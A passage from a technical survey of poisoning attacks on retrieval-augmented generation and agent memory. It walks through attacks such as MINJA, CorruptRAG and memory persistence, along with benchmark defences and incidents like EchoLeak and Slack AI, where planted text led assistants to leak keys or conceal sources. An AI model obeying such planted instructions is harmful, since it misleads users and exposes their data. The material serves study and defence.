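Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for write access and for a trigger. Their attack, MINJA, requires only that the attacker can talk to the agent and that all users share one memory. For example, an attacker might want a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A, so that a user receives the wrong prescription. The attack works in stages:

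1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false note that A's data are now stored under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning and looks up B. The system saves the question and the reasoning.
2. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its own earlier records and follows the same reasoning.
3. Eventually the attacker asks the question without any note, and the agent still looks up B. The saved record now contains a normal question with corrupted reasoning.
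4. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and copies its reasoning.

The researchers ran nine pairs like A and B for each row of the table. An injection succeeded if the agent produced the corrupted reasoning for one of the attacker's questions, and an attack succeeded if the agent did so for a later user's question.

| Agent and task | Injection success | Attack success | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
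|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent with GPT-4, patient records (MIMIC-III) | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent with GPT-4, medication (eICU) | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| Shopping agent with GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| Shopping agent with GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Quiz agent with GPT-4 (MMLU) | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Quiz agent with GPT-4o (MMLU) | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

The rates average 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. They are easier to interpret than AgentPoison's harmful outcomes because an agent is unlikely to swap one particular patient or product for another by chance.

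MINJA needed a much larger share of the memory, however. The attacker asked 15 questions alongside 50 from ordinary users, or 10 alongside 30 for the quiz agent, so about a quarter of the questions came from the attacker, even without counting the shortened repeats. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on the medication and shopping tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients in MIMIC-III are so alike that ordinary records crowd out the planted ones.

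Later researchers have questioned how well these results hold in other settings. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original tests as largely idealised. *MemPoison* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, found that MINJA harmed normal tasks much more than the original tests had shown. In its tests, accuracy on ordinary questions was 50% with one MINJA record and below 20% with four, because the agent often retrieved the planted records for unrelated questions. An operator would probably notice such a large drop in accuracy.

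The attacker's messages are hard to spot because they resemble normal work. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag any message that might be risky. For MIMIC-III, it caught 123 of 135 attack messages but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary ones. For the shopping agent, it flagged no ordinary messages but caught only 53 of 135 attack messages. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

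### Persistence across sessions

Text that an agent reads can still affect its owner's private memory. Suppose the expense assistant reads passage E and saves a note that claims are due within 10 days. Deleting E from the shared drive does not delete the note, and the assistant may use the note in a later conversation without searching the drive.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such effects last. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, such as an email the agent read, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. Each task was a new session that carried over only the agent's memory and the state of the user's files and accounts. The attacker's aims included getting the agent to send an email, transfer $10 and recommend a particular hotel.

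The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, over 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. For the last column, another model had rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system, using practice tasks.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
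| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction in some form, so they differed mostly in retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short facts extracted from those records. In one banking test that the researchers inspected, the record contained the instruction word for word, but the returned facts omitted it.

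The agent usually did not act on the instruction after retrieving it. With A-MEM, it retrieved the instruction in 89.8% of tasks and acted on it in 23.4% of those, or 21% of all tasks. Rewriting the instruction barely changed how often A-MEM retrieved it, but doubled the share of retrievals that led to action to 47.1%.

The instruction also spread, because when an agent obeyed it, the system saved a record of that session that could contain the instruction. After rewriting, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included at least one entry created or altered after the original session. An operator who deleted only the original entry would leave working copies behind.

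In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task, the effect faded over time in four systems. More than 30 sessions later, Letta, which supplies some core notes in every session, still acted on the instruction in about 15% of tasks.

An assistant with a long history is harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory before the attack, agents acted on the attacker's instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. But low rates per task can add up, and with Memora the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of sequences.

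Stored text has the most influence when it looks relevant to the current task. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attacker used documents to plant false memories, such as an invented user preference. Models retrieved them for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. After retrieving a false memory for a related agent task, models used it 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1) of the time.

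The design of an agent's memory also affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two open agents. Hermes loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. Hermes was more vulnerable to every class of attack tested. It also saves information more freely, so automatic loading is not the only possible cause.

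Operators need to stop malicious text before the agent saves it. The attack in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) got instructions into memory in 73.7% of tests on OpenClaw and 66.9% on the coding agent Claude Code. A defensive prompt substantially reduced these writes but gave little protection against instructions already in memory. Checking each record separately may also not be enough, because the EvoBreak attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) uses stored experiences that are harmful only in combination. Security companies have also reported memory manipulation in commercial products, according to Yang and colleagues.

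### Misleading documents in a long conversation

Poisoned text can also build up within a single conversation if the system keeps earlier search results in the prompt. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, studied this with six scripted four-turn conversations about health, software security, finance, the environment and automation. In one conversation, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision, then how to reconcile sources that disagree about the risks, and finally what dose to take.

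At every turn the system retrieved five documents and added them to those it already had. The researchers had inserted false claims, such as that experts had found no risks, into 30% of the corpus. They varied whether the altered documents could appear throughout, only early, only late, or in changing proportions.

They then counted a third-turn reply as acknowledging a contradiction if it contained certain keywords, such as "however", and used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rate how dangerous each reply was. Human annotators later labelled a sample of 50 conversations per model. The table compares the two sets of results.

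| Model | Acknowledged conflict, keywords | Dangerous final answer, automated judge | Acknowledged conflict, people | Dangerous final answer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% | 28% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% | 14% | 11% |

By the automated measures, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rates of both acknowledging contradictions and giving dangerous final answers. But the automated judge's ratings agreed poorly with people's, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), while two human annotators reached 0.66 with each other. The judge rated 2.8 times as many replies dangerous as people did, largely because it misclassified warnings about a risk as endorsements of it. Its 67% figure for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore not a usable estimate of how often the model gives dangerous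 advice. People put the rate at 15% and found the smaller Qwen model slightly more dangerous.

The human labels do support the broader pattern, since they suggest that noticing a contradiction did little to make a model safer. Conversations where a model had acknowledged a contradiction and those where it had not differed by only about two percentage points or less in how often the final answer was dangerous. This held for each of the four models, and the difference was not always in the same direction. The evidence is modest because few replies in the sample acknowledged a contradiction, and some of the published percentages do not fit the stated sample sizes. For Mistral, an acknowledgment rate of 8% in 50 conversations is four conversations, and the reported danger rate of 6.3% among them would be a quarter of one reply.

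The study provides less evidence about the effect of accumulating documents. Judged danger rose sharply at the third turn, to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it still reached 87% when the system kept the dialogue and dropped the earlier documents. Keeping the documents added two points for Mistral and six for Llama 3. The third question also asks the model to discuss risks, and the judge tended to misread such discussion. Every timing pattern included misleading documents at some point, so there is no conversation without them for comparison.

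The open models in the main tests are also small and date from 2024 or earlier. By the same judge's ratings, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave dangerous final answers in at most 0.5% of conversations under the ordinary prompt.

Yu and colleagues tried to make the models more careful. When told to identify contradictions before answering, the models acknowledged them in 88% to 99% of cases, up from before, but their advice did not reliably become safer. Mistral's danger rate rose from 18% to 56% according to the judge, but barely changed according to human raters, going from 6% to 5%. Allowing the models to express uncertainty worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose danger rate in the human ratings fell from 15% to 8%, but Llama 3's rose from 11% to 13%.

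A model may therefore point out that its sources conflict and still recommend the dangerous option in its next reply. To find out whether a system handles poisoned text safely, operators have to check its final recommendation or action, and cannot rely on such a warning as a safeguard.

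## Comparisons across attacks, models and system designs

Success rates from separate papers cannot be ranked because each depends on how many passages the attacker plants, how many the system retrieves, which retriever and generator it uses, and how the researchers score the answers. PoisonedRAG shows how much these choices matter. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the black-box version of PoisonedRAG in a shared test called RAG Security Bench. The table compares their results with earlier ones, all on Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever.

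| Experiment | Planted passages per question | Top-k | Generator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG test | 5 | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| RAG Security Bench | 5 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| CorruptRAG test | 1 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 69% |
| CorruptRAG test, five correct passages added | 1 | 10 | GPT-4o-mini | 14% |
| RAG Security Bench, large expansion of the corpus | 5 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 3% |

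GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer more often with one planted passage than with five. More planted passages should not weaken an attack, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions, wrong answers and scoring.

### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

RAG Security Bench removes most of these differences. By default, the system retrieves the top five results with Contriever and generates answers with GPT-4o-mini, which also judges them. Each kind of attack has its own list of 100 questions, and the system doesn't give the attacker's answer to any of them before the attack. Each result is the average of five runs.

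Seven of the thirteen attacks, including PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ordinary prompt injection, try to produce a chosen answer. In ordinary prompt injection, the passage contains an instruction to the generator to give that answer. Another three use the blocker documents of Shafran and colleagues, and the last three cause refusals when a trigger appears. Some attacks had F1 retrieval scores of 1.00 with a top-k of five, which is possible only if the attacker plants exactly five passages per question. CorruptRAG therefore appears to have been tested with five passages, although it was designed to work with one.

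The researchers also made two larger versions of each question set by adding passages that contain the correct answer. In the original Natural Questions corpus, the top five passages for most questions include only one that contains the correct answer. The table gives the range of success rates across the five question sets.

| Attack | Original sets | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
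| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62–91% | 11–35% | 3–11% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 90–100% | 9–33% | 3–10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS (fixed template) | 76–100% | 5–18% | 0–3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten as prose) | 88–99% | 47–66% | 12–44% |
| Blocker with an explicit instruction | 68–100% | 0–3% | 0–2% |
| Blocker found by trial and error | 35–80% | 0–3% | 0–2% |

Every attack in the table weakened, but for different reasons. On the medium version of Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG placed an average of 2.4 passages among the five retrieved and succeeded on 11% of questions. CorruptRAG-AK placed slightly fewer, 2.0 on average, yet succeeded on 50%. The generator usually followed the correct passages over PoisonedRAG's, while CorruptRAG-AK's passages gave it a reason to distrust its other sources. CorruptRAG-AS failed mostly because its passages were rarely retrieved, with an average of 0.35 in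 the top five. In its designers' own test with added correct passages, it still succeeded 80% of the time, but that system retrieved ten passages, which left more room for the planted one.

An operator could therefore gain some protection by storing the same fact in several places. That is easier for well-documented public facts than for something like an expense deadline, which may appear in only one document.

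Retrieving more passages helped much less than adding correct ones. On the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks worked about as well with 30 retrieved passages as with five, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. Systems that ranked passages by inner product were easier to attack than those that used cosine similarity, especially for white-box attackers. An inner product grows with the length of the embedding, so an attacker can raise the score by making the embedding longer as well as by pointing it towards the question's embedding.

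Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never caused a refusal with GPT-4o-mini on any original set, because its passages almost never reached the top five. Zhang and colleagues say they reproduced the attack faithfully. With Gemini as the generator, however, Phantom's success rate in the benchmark was 43% on Natural Questions. Retrieval does not depend on the generator, so nearly all of those refusals must have been caused by something other than Phantom's passages, as many of the Gemma models' refusals were in Phantom's original tests.

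### Defences and models in the benchmark

The table shows how six of the seven defences performed on the original Natural Questions set. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the percentage of correct answers.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Prompt injection, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | Blocker with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 27 | 94 / 2 | 88 / 4 | 85 / 15 |
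| Rewording the question | 62 / 25 | 93 / 1 | 83 / 4 | 88 / 11 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 / 27 | 94 / 3 | 89 / 4 | 85 / 15 |
| InstructRAG | 57 / 39 | 41 / 54 | 62 / 37 | 7 / 79 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 / 39 | 42 / 42 | 69 / 23 | 8 / 78 |
| RobustRAG | 31 / 43 | 28 / 39 | 26 / 46 | 53 / 42 |
| TrustRAG | 5 / 68 | 3 / 72 | 4 / 70 | 1 / 75 |

InstructRAG has the generator reason about which passages to trust, and AstuteRAG compares the passages with information the generator learned in training. Both defenses cut the success rate of planted instructions by more than half but barely reduced that of PoisonedRAG's false facts. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success rate from 88% to 26%, even though planted passages filled nearly all of the top five results, far more than its guarantee covers.

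TrustRAG removes suspicious passages, then uses the generator's own knowledge to help settle the remaining conflicts. Its strong results probably depend on the questions being about public facts. In the PoisonedRAG test, the top five retrieved passages included an average of 0.2 clean ones, so at most 20% of the questions had any clean passage in the prompt. TrustRAG answered 68% correctly, so it must have answered at least 48% of the questions correctly without any clean evidence, presumably from what the generator had learned in training. The generator has no such knowledge of a company's private rules.

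The same limit applies to FLARE, a design that searches only when the generator seems to need more information. It resisted the attacks well because it often skipped retrieval, but it cannot do that when a question is about an internal document. Most of the other advanced designs in the benchmark remained vulnerable to passages written for ordinary RAG, because they still answer from retrieved text. Conversations with several turns were harder to attack because the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, and the new wording matched the planted passages less closely.

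The researchers also tested ten generators released in 2024 and 2025, and all were vulnerable. They single out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as markedly more resistant, but its advantage was mostly against injected instructions. Ordinary prompt injection succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude and on 83% to 94% with the other nine models. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 56% with Claude and on 54% to 76% with the others. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 79% with Claude.

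### One poisoned passage in four designs

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn compared four system designs that all used GPT-5-mini as the generator. Each design faced one poisoned passage per question. All 921 questions had a correct passage in the top ten before the attack, so every design had access to good evidence.

- Ordinary RAG retrieves ten passages once and answers from them together.
- Agentic RAG lets the model search repeatedly, reword its searches and open individual documents until it decides to answer.
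- The debate design, MADAM-RAG, gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
- The recursive design collects every passage from each Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results, usually about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to search and compare them and calls itself on selected parts.

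Korn tested two kinds of false passage, CorruptRAG-AK and a plain statement in an encyclopedic style that did not copy the question or attack other sources. The success rates below cover only questions that the design had answered correctly before the attack. For the plain statement, they also exclude cases where the system did not retrieve it.

| Design | Correct answers, no attack | Success, CorruptRAG-AK | Success, plain false passage |
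|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |

Three designs were almost equally accurate without an attack, but CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more than three times as often against ordinary RAG as against the recursive design.

Korn separated the effects of retrieval and wording to explain CorruptRAG-AK's advantage over the plain passage. Across all 921 questions with ordinary RAG, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 83.0% and the plain passage on 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 percentage points. On the questions for which the system retrieved both false passages, the gap was 32.2 points, which only the wording could explain. The remaining 18.0 points reflect CorruptRAG-AK's better retrieval. With the agent, wording accounted for 30.2 points of the 34.5-point gap. Better filtering of search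 results would therefore leave most of the agent's problem unsolved, unless the filter removed the poisoned passage altogether.

The agent probably resists plain errors because it can look for a second source. A second source helps less when the poisoned passage explains why other sources disagree with it. When the agent answered CorruptRAG-AK questions wrongly, 63% of its replies repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching reinforces the attacker's claim, though an agent that gives longer explanations would also repeat more of the passage.

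The experiment cannot separate two possible causes of the recursive design's result. The model may have reasoned better by comparing passages, or the false passage may have had less influence among 2,600 others than among ten. The design is also slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for ordinary RAG.

The debate design was the only one that CorruptRAG-AK's wording did not affect. The difference from the plain passage was −1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The copies of the model pass on their answers but not the passages, which may remove the attacker's wording. But the design still accepted about half of the false claims it retrieved, and it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differs from the original MADAM-RAG, so the result may underestimate how well debate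 can work.

Korn's attacker wrote each passage without knowing which design would read it. Choi and colleagues' KidnapRAG shows that an attacker who targets an agent's sequence of searches can do much better than one who reuses PoisonedRAG. The 43.8% therefore measures how well an attack on ordinary RAG carries over to an agent, and an attack tailored to the agent might succeed more often.

Korn also points out that the 58-point spread between designs is larger than the effect of five of the seven defences in RAG Security Bench. But one result comes from tests with one planted passage out of ten and the other from tests with about five out of five, so the comparison does not show that choosing another design is better than adding a defence.

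### When stopping an attack leaves the user without an answer

A low attack success rate means that the system seldom gives the attacker's answer. It may instead give the right answer, a different wrong answer, or none. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of with or without the poison and with or without the defence. They could then see what happened to individual questions instead of comparing two averages.

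Let P be the share of questions on which a defence removes the attacker's answer, and J the share on which that answer appears only after the defence is switched on. The net reduction is

N = P − J.

The test used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B generating answers from the top five passages retrieved by Contriever. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, a version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies but introduced it into 20 others, so the net number of attacks prevented (N) was zero. Counting only the prevented attacks would have made the defense look successful.

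Those counts came from searching each reply for the attacker's text, which was also misleading. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 replies that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to have prevented, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to have introduced. In the other 14, the system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG had looked useless under the text search, but a model judge that looked for endorsement found that it reduced successful attacks from 35 to 11, the best result of the three defences they compared.

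A detector that examines the gaps between retrieval scores is the clearest case of a defence that stops an attack but fails the user. If the pattern looks unusual, the system declines to answer. Dahal and Xiong set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions. The table shows how the system handled the 100 HotpotQA questions.

| | One poisoned passage per question | Five poisoned passages per question |
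|---|---|---|
| Replies containing the attacker's answer, no detector | 60 | 96 |
| Of these, replaced by a refusal | 59 | 0 |
| Replies still containing the attacker's answer | 1 | 96 |
| Of these questions, answered correctly because of the detector | 0 | 0 |

This defence ranks best by attack success rate, which falls from 60% to 1% in the first column, but that rate does not count the questions left unanswered. The detector blocked 59 questions that the attack would otherwise have hijacked, and the prompts for some of them may have contained the correct passage. It separated poisoned from clean prompts almost perfectly in this test, so it probably also blocked most of the other 40 questions, including any that the system had answered correctly despite the poison. An attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from answering questions on a topic would have succeeded with one passage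 per question.

The second column shows that the protection disappears if the attacker plants more text. With five poisoned passages per question, planted text filled the whole top five, leaving no clean passages for it to stand out against, and the detector caught none of the 96.

A defence can also damage answers when there is no attack. On 200 separate HotpotQA questions with clean passages, the judge marked 87 answers correct without a defence. With TrustRAG, it marked 20 of those 87 as still correct and 5 as lost, and could not decide about the other 62. TrustRAG often writes long explanations, which are hard to compare with a short reference answer, and Dahal and Xiong do not establish whether those 62 answers are useful or evasive. The counts of 20 and 5 are also approximate, because the judge and the human annotators agreed on correctness in only 50 of the 68 cases where the judge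 gave a definite verdict.

The simplest defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that a warning greatly reduced the effect of a false sentence on GPT-5.5, so an operator cannot assume that the same kind of warning works on every model. The comparison of defences used a small test set and adapted versions, so its exact ranking may not carry over to the original systems.

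### Injected instructions and current frontier models

Most of the generators in these comparisons are older than the best models now in use. In 2026, developers published tests of newer models against instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. The table gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported them, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

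| Model | Setting | Success counted if | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, no safeguards | Any of 200 attempts works | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | The first attempt works | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Any of 200 attempts works | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Any of 200 attempts works | 57.1% |
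| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, computer use and other tools | Any of 15 attempts works | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and other tools, with safeguards | Any of 15 attempts works | 8.5% |

The setting made more difference to Opus 4.6 than the safeguards did. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁵). The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the model must have consistently resisted some attacks and been easy to defeat with others. An attacker can therefore usually succeed on a particular task even when the average success rate is much lower.

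The two GPT results come from the same 1,810 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from a public competition. The attacks are designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% is good evidence of progress between the two models, though the safeguards may account for some of the drop.

OpenAI also tested the models against its own automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so the Gray Swan result is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. In another test, a browsing agent found a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The researchers designed the board to provoke this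 behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Anthropic's models improved too, but not on every measure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but the model scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

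These results make the older rates for planted instructions poor estimates for current models. HijackRAG's 91% came from Llama 3 8B, and RAG Security Bench's 65% to 94% came from models released in 2024 and 2025. But the newer tests measure something slightly different. HijackRAG aimed for a harmless phrase and RAG Security Bench for a wrong answer, while Gray Swan's attacks aim for harmful actions, which a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to the source of the request. The Gray Swan figures therefore don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would obey a planted instruction to add a link or recommend a product. They also don't show whether a poisoned passage would reach the top-k results from a large corpus, because the tests start from content that the agent encounters during its task.

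They also do not change the results for false facts. Training against prompt injection teaches a model not to follow commands in reference text, but RAG is meant to make the model use the facts in that text. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat the false deadline in passage E.

Korn's results for GPT-5-mini and Jeripity Venkata's for GPT-5.5 show that recent models remain vulnerable to false facts. Zhou and colleagues found much lower rates for GPT-5.6, which shows that the result depends heavily on the test.

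## What has been observed in deployed products

There is less evidence about commercial products than about laboratory systems. Security researchers have hijacked live products to show that it can happen, but they rarely measured how often it works. Microsoft has found companies trying to plant recommendations in people's AI assistants, but it counted the attempts without measuring how many changed the assistants' answers. Public databases omit hijacks that nobody noticed or reported.

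### A colleague's document in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they have permission to read. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested what an untrusted employee could do by saving a document on the company's shared drive. The title refers to the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which someone tricks a program into misusing permissions that they don't have themselves.

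The researchers invented a company with three employees. Alice, a regional manager, wrote a genuine report that jacket sales had risen. Eve, who worked under Alice, saved a false report that sales had fallen and shared it with the others. Bob, the sales director, then asked Copilot about jacket sales.

The false report did not work on its own. Copilot retrieved, described and linked to both documents, so Bob could see that they conflicted. After Eve added a sentence claiming that her report overruled all others, Copilot described only the fall in sales. CorruptRAG's passage similarly gives the generator a reason to disregard competing sources.

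Adding a request to leave out the source for privacy reasons removed the link to Eve's report, so Bob could not check who had written it. Adding a notice that the report was confidential made Copilot refuse to discuss the sales figures at all, although Alice's report still contained the answer. Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents caused the same kind of refusal in the laboratory.

The sample answers in the paper combine the percentage declines from Eve's report with the revenue figures from Alice's. Either Copilot mixed the two reports or the researchers did not copy its answers exactly.

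RoyChowdhury and colleagues also measured how quickly the attacks took effect. They filled a drive with genuine documents on one topic, added false ones, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed. The table gives the delay in seconds.

| Effect on Copilot's answer | 100 genuine documents, 1 false | 500 genuine, 5 false | 500 genuine, 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the false document | 74 | 336 | 406 |
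| Gives no source | 213 | 623 | 687 |
| Refuses to answer | 284 | 672 | 712 |

The researchers attribute the delays to the time Copilot needs to index new documents. They do not report how often each attack failed, so the table does not show success rates.

Fast indexing matters for attacks that depend on trial and error. At 74 seconds per trial, Shafran and colleagues' search for a blocker would take a little over four days, compared with almost 14 years if the index updated once a day. An employee with access to the assistant could run such a search, unless the operator noticed thousands of edits to one file.

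Deleting the false report did not stop the attack at once, because Copilot answers from an index rather than the files themselves. It kept using the false text for about 42 seconds on average after the researchers deleted the document, and for about 74 seconds when they removed only the text and kept the file. These periods are short, but a user may already have pasted the false figures into another report, which Copilot can then retrieve for other people. The researchers describe this kind of spread but did not measure it.

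On their *ConfusedPilot* website, the researchers say they saw the same problem in RAG systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. They mainly blame how companies set up access controls. Neither the paper nor the website describes a response from Microsoft. The company and sales figures in the experiment were fictional, so no customers were harmed.

### A stranger's email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

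Eve needed an account at the company, but in January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in the same product that an outsider could exploit by sending an email. They named it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the case in *EchoLeak*, relying mainly on Aim Security's account.

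An attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and it retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot then puts confidential details from those files into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacts that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

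Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still works only if the employee asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the attacker's email. Reddy and Gujral do not report how often ordinary questions would do this.

The attack got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The injected text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image.

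Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft published an advisory on June 11 and said that customers did not need to do anything. It had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. An outsider could have used the attack to steal data during at least the four months between the flaw's discovery and its repair, but the only people known to have used it are the researchers who reported it.

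EchoLeak also shows that an operator can limit the harm without making the model immune to injected instructions. The theft required both a hijacked answer and software that contacted an address in that answer. Blocking that contact would have kept the data inside the company even if Copilot had obeyed the email. It would not have helped Bob, because he was harmed by believing the answer.

### A public channel in Slack

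PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an earlier leak in a workplace chat service. Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's messages. In August 2024, it searched the private channels a user belonged to and every public channel, including ones the user had never joined.

The attacker needed an account in the same workspace but didn't need access to the victim's private messages. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user had stored an API key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted one message containing instructions in it.

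When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the private message and the attacker's message. It replied with a false error notice and a link for logging in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker's website. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to click a link.

The victim had little chance of finding the cause, because Slack AI cited only the user's own private channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and received a link to a fake login page, and this time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were unpredictable, which makes them a poor safeguard.

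PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that messages in public channels are meant to be searchable by everyone in the workspace. Slack was correct about the permissions but did not address the attack, in which Slack AI had permission to read both the attacker's public message and the private message, and put them in the same prompt. The attacker never gained permission to read the private message.

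PromptArmor then published its findings. Salesforce, which owns Slack, told the news site Candid.Technology that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances".

Slack AI also began searching uploaded files on the day of PromptArmor's first report. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need an account, because an employee could download a poisoned PDF and upload it to Slack without knowing what it contained. PromptArmor considered this attack highly likely to work but had not tested it, because its testing ended before the change.

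### Web pages in AI search

Text retrieved from the open web can mislead a system even when nobody is attacking it. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated summary above the ordinary search results, told a user to mix glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice matched a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier. Tan, Zhao and colleagues named their paper *Glue pizza and eat rocks* after this answer and another from the same month that recommended eating small rocks.

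The joke accidentally met both conditions for a successful hijack. It was about cheese that would not stick to pizza, so it closely matched the search. It also read like a practical tip, and the generator repeated it as one. Scoring passages by relevance does not in itself rank a joke below serious advice on the same problem.

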